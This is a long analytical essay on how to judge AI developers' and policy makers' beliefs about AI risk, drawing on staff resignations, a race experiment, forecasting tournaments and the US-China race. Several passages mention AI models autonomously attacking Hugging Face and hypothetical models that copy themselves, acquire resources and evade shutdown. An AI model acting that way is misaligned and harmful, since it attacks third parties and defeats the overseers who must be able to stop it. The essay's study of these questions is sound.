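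Coxon objected mainly to the premise that the race is inevitable. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed a translation of the posts, in which he calls accepting the race an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from inside a private company. He argued that anyone who joins the race to solve alignment sooner should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available. He thought there might be a better one. Warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had, he believed, made an agreement between American developers more feasible, though preventing a global race might take a step as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

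Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The shares might soon have been worth a great deal, since Anthropic was reportedly hoping to go public as early as mid-October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Leaving when he did made it very hard to argue that his warning was a marketing stunt.

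Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, so he could in theory profit from damaging Anthropic, its main rival. But he criticized OpenAI's staff more harshly than Anthropic's, and the slowdown he wanted would probably reduce the value of both companies. His remaining financial interest therefore mostly conflicts with his message.

His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. He had also seen only four months of Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. He added that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic's staff overestimate how dangerous their rivals are, and the error supports their own work. That would fit motivated reasoning, but people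 who have watched those rivals closely might also have good reasons to fear them.

Two researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger said he was right about the danger and added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, called the thread "very worth reading" and added that developers cannot program AI to behave as they would like. These statements carried some risk, because both researchers were telling future investors that their employer could not reliably control its product. But the risk was probably small, since their chief executive soon said something similar.

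Dario Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. He pointed out that Coxon considered Anthropic the most responsible developer, and said that Coxon was criticising the pace of the whole industry rather than Anthropic. This is only half right, because Coxon's first post said that two companies, including Anthropic, were not acting responsibly. Coxon could believe that and still consider Anthropic the most responsible developer. Amodei repeated the part of Coxon's view that supports Anthropic's strategy and left out the part that challenges it. Selective memory could explain the omission, but so could a wish to defend the company on television.

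Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger, but they disagree about what would happen if a careful company slowed down. Amodei told CNN that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology, a prediction that could turn out to be false. So the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, is only partly right to conclude from Amodei's agreement that the dispute was never about the facts.

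### What departures, shares and pledges can show

Leaving a job is usually better evidence of what someone believes than staying in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the employees who believe in their company's strategy stay for another year, and that 80% of those who doubt it also stay because they like their colleagues and need the salary. An observer starts out thinking that an employee is equally likely to be a believer or a doubter. If she stays, the observer should be only 54% confident that she believes in the strategy. If she leaves, the observer should be 80% confident that she doubts it. When employees' shares are worth more, more doubters will stay, so staying will be weaker evidence of belief.

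Even departures can be hard to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left earlier in 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore complained in *Doom and Gloom* that the letter contained almost no specifics. PC Gamer joked that Sharma's shares might have just vested, and noted that three other people who had recently left Anthropic seemed to be staying in AI. A move to another AI company is poor evidence of alarm about AI in general, though it may show what someone thinks of the employer they left.

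Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably already received their shares. Leaving therefore cost them less, so their departures are weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's. But they had also had more time to learn about the technology, so their judgement may deserve more weight than his. Publicity is not evidence of sincerity or good judgement. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts received 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, but Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that other people had already said much the same thing.

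AI staff's shareholdings are poor evidence of whether they expect extinction. Cheng and colleagues could learn what managers believed from their homes, because a manager who expected a housing crash could sell his house and be better off than his neighbours afterwards. A researcher who expects everyone to die gains nothing by selling her shares, because the cash would be as useless as the shares. Her decision mostly reflects what she thinks the shares will be worth if people survive.

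Her savings would not reveal much either. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill her within a decade, she should value money she will receive in ten years about 10% less than she otherwise would. That equals roughly one percentage point of interest a year, which is too small to notice among ordinary differences in how people save. Critics who ask why worried researchers still pay into pensions expect a bigger change in behaviour than the belief implies.

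Share sales could still reveal narrower beliefs. Staff who privately expected governments to halt the training of frontier models would have good reason to sell beforehand. But employees might also sell to buy a house or to diversify, and others might keep their shares because they are not yet allowed to sell. Researchers would need to compare people who were free to sell with similar people at other technology companies, just as Cheng and colleagues needed analysts as a comparison group. Decisions by whole companies are ambiguous too. Hindustan Times reports that some sceptics think OpenAI and Anthropic are waiting to go public for financial rather than safety reasons.

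In the week of Coxon's resignation, Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up the whole value of his shares "in a heartbeat" to make humanity's survival 1% more likely, according to Hindustan Times. Nobody can offer him that trade, so he gave up nothing by saying it. He may well mean it, but even a selfish person might give up a fortune to improve their own chance of survival. The statement also concerns how much he fears AI, not whether he is right that working at Anthropic helps.

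An employee who gave her shares away but kept her job would provide better evidence. If she remained just as confident in the company a year later, the shares probably hadn't been supporting her belief, although her salary and friendships still might be. A promise to give money to charity later is weaker evidence, because the donor still wants the company to grow so there is more to give.

Signing a public letter requires even less sacrifice than making a pledge. Amodei himself signed the July letter on pacing AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), so an Anthropic employee took little risk by signing it too. His signature also weakens the idea that staff accepted the need to slow down before he did.

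### Taking risks without misjudging them

Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than its best public one on 28 August 2026. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face just over five weeks earlier. People who see a risk clearly may still take it if they are competing with someone who might take it first, so the decision does not by itself show that OpenAI's leaders disbelieve their own warnings or have persuaded themselves the risk is under control.

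Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this with 340 people recruited online. Each played a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

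A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A winner in the 90% version who had chosen unsafe development in half of the rounds would have a 45% chance of losing everything. Players had to pass a test on the rules and could see their current risk on the screen throughout, so they had little room for wishful thinking about it.

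The rules make some unsafe choices sensible even in the 90% version. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the expected length. If both players always choose safe development, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins, has a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, while the other gets 8.6. But if both always choose unsafe development, each can expect only about 7. A player who understands all this might still take a risk, either to win or because they expect the other player to take one.

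From the second round on, players made unsafe choices 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. A player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, also did not predict how often they made unsafe choices.

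After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. In one analysis, this more than doubled the odds, but in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves. The researchers acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and do not establish cause. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development,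 funded Han's work on the subject, so the paper deserves as much scrutiny as one from an AI developer.

The game also differs from AI development in that a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. But players who knew the odds and would bear the loss themselves still made unsafe choices more than half the time, so risky choices don't prove that someone underestimates the risk. An AI company that takes large risks may therefore believe exactly what it says about them.

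A developer's behaviour when it is ahead is more revealing, because it then has less reason to fear its rivals. A company that takes risks because of competition should become more careful as its lead grows, while one that has convinced itself its models are safe enough should change little. Anthropic held back Mythos in early 2026, when by Amodei's account it was several months ahead, as one would expect if competition had been driving its risk-taking. Outsiders could look for the same pattern at other developers by comparing each company's lead with how long it tests its models before release.

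## Using forecasts and structured disagreement to see who updates

A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone cannot profit from that belief, so her savings are weak evidence of it. But she can write down what she expects AI to do by a certain date, and how likely she thinks it is. If she is wrong, she will find it hard to claim that she had expected the outcome all along.

Beliefs without dates are much easier to protect from contrary evidence. Suppose that in 2022 one person said AI would soon be good at mathematics, and another said it was mostly hype. When a model solves some very hard problems in 2025, the first says this is what "soon" meant, and the second says such problems never required real understanding. Each may sincerely remember meaning that. Forecasts with a number and a date are harder to reinterpret, although somebody still has to decide whether the event happened.

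### Scoring a forecast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given it 2.3%.

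The most common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The experts' forecast of 8.6% scores (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of 0% would have scored 1, the worst possible.

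This rule penalises exaggeration. Suppose a chief executive privately thinks his next model has a 30% chance of passing a test, but tells investors 90%. If he is right about the 30%, his expected score is 0.57, which is worse than the 0.21 he would expect from an honest forecast. Scoring discourages strategic speech as long as he cares more about his score than about his company's share price.

For unlikely events, a likelihood ratio is more useful than the Brier score, which hardly distinguishes a forecast of 2.3% from one of 0.1%. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so an observer who had trusted both groups equally should now be about 79% confident in the experts' view of AI's progress in mathematics. A fair test needs many questions, because this is a large shift to base on one.

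### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad question was one of 172 in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

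Even with that incentive, neither group persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about AI's near future, so different short-term expectations don't fully explain the gap.

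By September 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 questions. Overall, the experts and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate, but both had underestimated AI. Across the olympiad and three tests of language models, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%.

Both groups had overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. People who work on a technology may tend to overestimate its pace, through selection or wishful thinking,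 and then seem to have good foresight when it happens to advance quickly. A handful of questions in two fields can't establish this, but the pattern is a reason not to treat the experts' success on AI as proof that they were unbiased.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, so a company that wants a forecast should probably poll its staff rather than ask its chief executive.

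The institute found no correlation between people's short-term accuracy scores and their estimates of existential risk. It had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust.

### The search for cruxes

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for worrying about AI. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

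They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% and explained their reasons well. The other 11 were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI and were likely to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was concerned about AI risk and funded the project, recommended many of them. Both groups were therefore unusually committed to their positions, and the results cannot show how ordinary experts would respond.

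Over eight weeks, the participants debated online and held regular one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had extra reading on the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

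The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. They chose 33 for quick forecasts and four for closer study. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. A good crux has to be reasonably likely and substantially change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

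The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
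| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance that evaluators would find these abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Learning the answer should shrink the gap between them by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%, averaged over the two outcomes. If evaluators found the abilities, the two would move further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They would move closer only if years passed without the abilities appearing.

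For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics cared far more about what superforecasters would come to think. This resembles C. Thi Nguyen's echo chambers, whose members distrust outsiders. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. The forecasts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

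People also seem to be poor at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate was 37% when they had ten minutes to think, but when they had an hour it was 17%, below where they had started. They also often said that particular government policies would make little difference to their estimates, but three of them later lowered their estimates because governments had started to respond. A company that sincerely names a stopping condition could likewise be wrong about what it will do when the condition is met.

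Even a carefully worded question can leave room for argument. Another crux was whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it had sought power, for example by hacking autonomously. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September the company paused training and testing of its strongest models. A worried forecaster might count this as a yes, while a sceptic could reply that pausing a model's training and testing does not disable it.

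### The 2026 update

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the LEAP panel, which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from April and May.

The panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had also answered in 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months. The superforecasters' larger move is encouraging because superforecasters had underestimated AI by more than the experts had in the 2022 tournament.

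Both the experts and the superforecasters still expected artificial general intelligence to take decades. The median forecaster in each group saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The demanding definition required the AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Impacts surveys found that questions about whole occupations produce much later dates than questions about tasks.

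The panel may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. The experts forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could already complete 3.1-hour tasks with the same reliability.

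### Facts, causes and values

If people disagreed about AI risk because they had different values, better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to find where opposing arguments diverge in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which scientists and executives talk at length about AI.

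Two models separately broke down each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined their results. They labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement, and filled in premises that a speaker left unstated. The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in more than 9,000 pairings and traced each conflict back to the premises that caused it.

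Claims about cause and effect accounted for 40% of these root disagreements and forecasts for 26%. Current facts made up 39% of all the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Values accounted for only 11%. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values mattered more in arguments about whether AI companions can replace human relationships.

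Two human coders checked a sample covering 30 speakers, which makes the labels more credible. But one podcaster chose the guests, and people defending a position in public may leave out the reason that matters most to them. Koçak and colleagues do not say why anyone holds their views.

Their finding is compatible with motivated reasoning in the debate. Kunda found that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can construct a reasonable case for it. Someone who wants to build AI will therefore find it easier to persuade himself that failures will be recoverable than that extinction would be acceptable. Motivated reasoning can most easily affect forecasts and causal claims, because no one can check them yet.

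### Developers' own forecasts

Nobody seems to have scored the developers' public forecasts systematically. The available examples are ones people remember because they were strikingly right or wrong, so any overall verdict has to be tentative.

Developers have done best with narrow technical predictions. OpenAI forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and the forecast was very close. Before training finished, it also recorded forecasts of how GPT-4 would perform on groups of coding problems. Most were good, though the model did worse than forecast on the easiest group. OpenAI assessed the accuracy of its own forecasts, but it made them before seeing the results.

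Forecasts of broader milestones have tended to be too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, AI was not writing 90% of code in general. Amodei replied that it was doing so at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. His original forecast had not been limited to those companies, so his reply looks like the kind of reinterpretation that forecasts with specific dates are supposed to expose. He was still right about the direction, and a sceptic who expected AI to remain a minor aid to programmers would have been less accurate.

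Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. On any ordinary reading, it was not. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, a forecast nobody can score because "might" is compatible with either outcome. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, and that period is not over.

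Developers have probably been closer to the truth about AI's general direction than the superforecasters of 2022, who underestimated progress. But their successes may reflect access to unreleased models more than judgement, since a chief executive who predicts what models will do in six months may already have seen one do it. Developers can also help make their predictions come true by assigning staff and computers to the task.

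Some of the missed forecasts may have been strategic, because predicting fast progress attracts investors and recruits. If executives gave the same early dates in an anonymous poll, overconfidence would be the more likely explanation.

### From capability to strategy

A developer that correctly predicts what AI will be able to do shows that it understands AI's progress, but this is very weak evidence that the developer is right to build AI. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon will both have predicted it correctly, but that could not show whether Hubinger was right to stay at Anthropic or Coxon was right to leave.

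A developer learns within months whether its predictions about a model's abilities were right, and can correct its methods if they were wrong, but it gets no such feedback on its strategy. The tournament's results also suggest caution, since forecasters' accuracy over three years did not show whose views of existential risk were more reliable.

Developers could make forecasts about strategy for others to score. Before a release, Anthropic could publish the probability that a named rival will launch a competing model within two months, and compare this with how often rivals launch at other times. It could also forecast how many companies will copy a new safety rule within a year. In a similar exercise on AI research, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how fast progress would become under several hypothetical conditions.

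Anthropic's hopes for its Responsible Scaling Policy, only some of which came true, are about the closest thing to a record of this kind. But Anthropic never gave probabilities, so nobody can say how surprised it should have been. Its critics could also make their predictions easier to score. For example, CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month when the time comes to pause, but gives no date.

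### Why disagreement lasts

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with identical beliefs, and who know each other's current estimates, cannot keep disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species have often gone extinct because a more intelligent one arrived. Neither starting point is irrational, and eight weeks of discussion produced little new evidence to decide between them.

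A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333 to move from 0.1% to the concerned group's 25%. If METR found that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic would move from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a ratio of about 10. Two or three independent findings of that strength would move a sceptic most of the way to the concerned group's view, or past it. On paper, at least, these sceptics are not insulated, because they named evidence that would raise their estimate tenfold.

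Forecasters who consider a risk very unlikely can expect to change their minds very little without being stubborn. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

Much of the dispute concerns events that are a long way off. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, for a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. They could therefore see much the same world in 2030 and still disagree, without either group having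 ignored evidence.

Failure to converge is also common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. A debate about AI that ends with little convergence is therefore weak evidence that anyone in it is reasoning badly.

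A stronger test will come when the cruxes are resolved. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities and the sceptics stay at 0.1%, the sceptics will not have updated as they predicted. The test is less severe for the concerned group, whose median member would fall only from 25% to about 23% if seven years passed without evaluators finding those abilities.

The same exercise would reveal more if it were applied to the case for building. An organiser could ask developers' staff, and equally informed critics who also fear AI, how much a particular company raises or lowers the risk. The organiser would then look for cruxes that can be resolved within a year, such as whether rivals speed up after a release or copy a safeguard. People can reasonably keep disagreeing about extinction in 2100 because the decisive evidence is so far away, but they have much less excuse when the question is how competitors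 will behave next spring.

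## Applying the tests to policy makers and the race with China

Many American policy makers firmly believe that the United States is in a race with China for advanced AI and would lose it by slowing down. In September 2026, Donald Trump pointed to America's lead over China when he played down calls to slow the industry.

Slowing down would lose America the race only if someone in China is trying to build the same thing, is close enough behind to overtake, and would probably keep going if America eased off. Evidence can count against each of these claims separately.

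The belief also assumes that coming second would be a disaster. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong essay, traces this to the idea that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead big enough to dominate the world. Without that assumption, a Chinese lead in AI might resemble China's lead in electric cars, which the US government dislikes but can tolerate.

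### What China's government is aiming at

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China does not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. The government was mainly trying to spread AI through the economy.

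Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes a similar case. China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also has not made a concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. The lack of centralisation is better evidence than the blueprint, because a government with a secret programme would leave it out of its published plans but would struggle to hide the chips it needed.

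In March 2026, China's 15th Five-Year Plan promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found no sharp break with earlier policy, and a commentary in Caixin, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), described the government's tone as remarkably subdued.

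Someone convinced that China is racing could read the phrase as an admission and the earlier silence as concealment, while someone convinced that it isn't could dismiss any phrase as vague. To learn anything from the next plan, both would have to say beforehand what a racing government would do, such as buy a certain number of chips for a single state laboratory.

Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those set out in their government's documents. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have much less money for it than their American rivals. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A Chinese company could still overtake America without direction from its government, so evidence about Beijing's aims is not enough to settle whether there is a race.

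### How far behind Chinese developers are

The best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

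These estimates compare released models. American developers also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories may be wider. The gap in chips is wider still, if Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, is right. He said in November that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

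Suppose American developers' true lead over Chinese developers is six months. If every American developer stopped work and Chinese developers continued at their present pace, the Chinese developers would catch up in six months. If American developers worked at half speed, catching up would take a year. A delay of a few weeks would leave most of the lead intact, but a long halt by America alone would use it up.

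Chinese developers might also slow down if they had less to copy. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused them of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a third of their pace comes from copying American models, and copying stopped helping once America stopped improving its models, they would need nine months to close the gap instead of six. So American officials who stress the copying are also giving a reason to think a slowdown would shrink America's lead less quickly than they fear. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and added that many AI companies use distillation, according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

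American officials have cited both a close race with China and a comfortable American lead as reasons to limit AI regulation. When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said it showed that the race was very competitive and Trump had been right to scrap Joe Biden's rules on AI. In May 2026 Trump postponed a new order on AI because America was ahead and he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

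Each argument is reasonable, since a country can want to move faster whether its lead is small or large. But if no lead would be large enough for officials to give up some of it for safety, the size of the lead is not a crux, and better measurements of it will not change anyone's mind. An official could show that it is a crux by naming a lead that would be large enough.

### Whether China would match restraint

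Dario Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down got a hostile reception in Beijing. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in the state-run *Global Times*, not from Xi Jinping. Daily Sabah reported in June that Sacks had also accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, so people on both sides of the supposed race have used that word to dismiss the company's warnings.

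A day later, however, Guo said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI getting out of control, and pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

Neither statement shows whether China would match American restraint, because nobody had offered China mutual restraint on equal terms. In the same essay, Amodei asked for cooperation on pacing and for continued limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if America wanted China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power. Someone could support both policies, but a Chinese official who rejects the package may be objecting only to the limits on chips and equipment.

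Since then the two governments have reached some smaller agreements. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that a new dialogue on "superintelligence" would cover how to test models before release. In November, the two leaders agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips.

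These agreements count against the idea that China will not discuss the dangers of AI. They are only weak evidence that China would slow down, because an alert channel doesn't require either country to do so. A better test would be for America to offer a short, checkable delay before each release if China did the same. If China refused, that would be real evidence for the race belief. If American officials never make such an offer because they are sure China would refuse, their belief is partly self-confirming.

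Even if all the claims are true, it does not follow that America should race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous because it raises the risks of great-power war, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. War could break out because a country that expects to lose everything once its rival builds superintelligence has a strong reason to attack before then.

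### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American officials were also convinced in the 1950s that a rival was pulling ahead in a decisive technology. Western observers at a Moscow air show in July 1955 counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber, but the Soviets had apparently flown some of the same aircraft past more than once. Official estimates the next year projected about 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, and Congress gave the US Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for. From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet bomber bases, and the photographs showed far fewer aircraft than expected. The Soviets had fewer than 200 heavy bombers at the end of the decade.

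By then Americans were worrying about missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In 1958, US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which would operate most of America's own missiles, usually gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the "missile gap" on his way to winning the presidency in 1960. The idea of a gap also helped Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

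Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, but could not say why without revealing the secret U-2 flights. The flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so failing to find missiles did not prove there were none. America recovered its first film from a spy satellite in August 1960, and that one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. In September, after more satellite photographs, they lowered the estimate to 10 to 25, though the true number was probably four.

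Air Force intelligence dissented from the September estimate and put the number of Soviet launchers at about 50, though it had seen the same photographs as everyone else. Its analysts may have sincerely believed that the Soviets were hiding launchers, but the Air Force had more to lose from a low number than the other services and was the slowest to accept one.

Public opinion took longer to change. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The government announced in October that America was well ahead, but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

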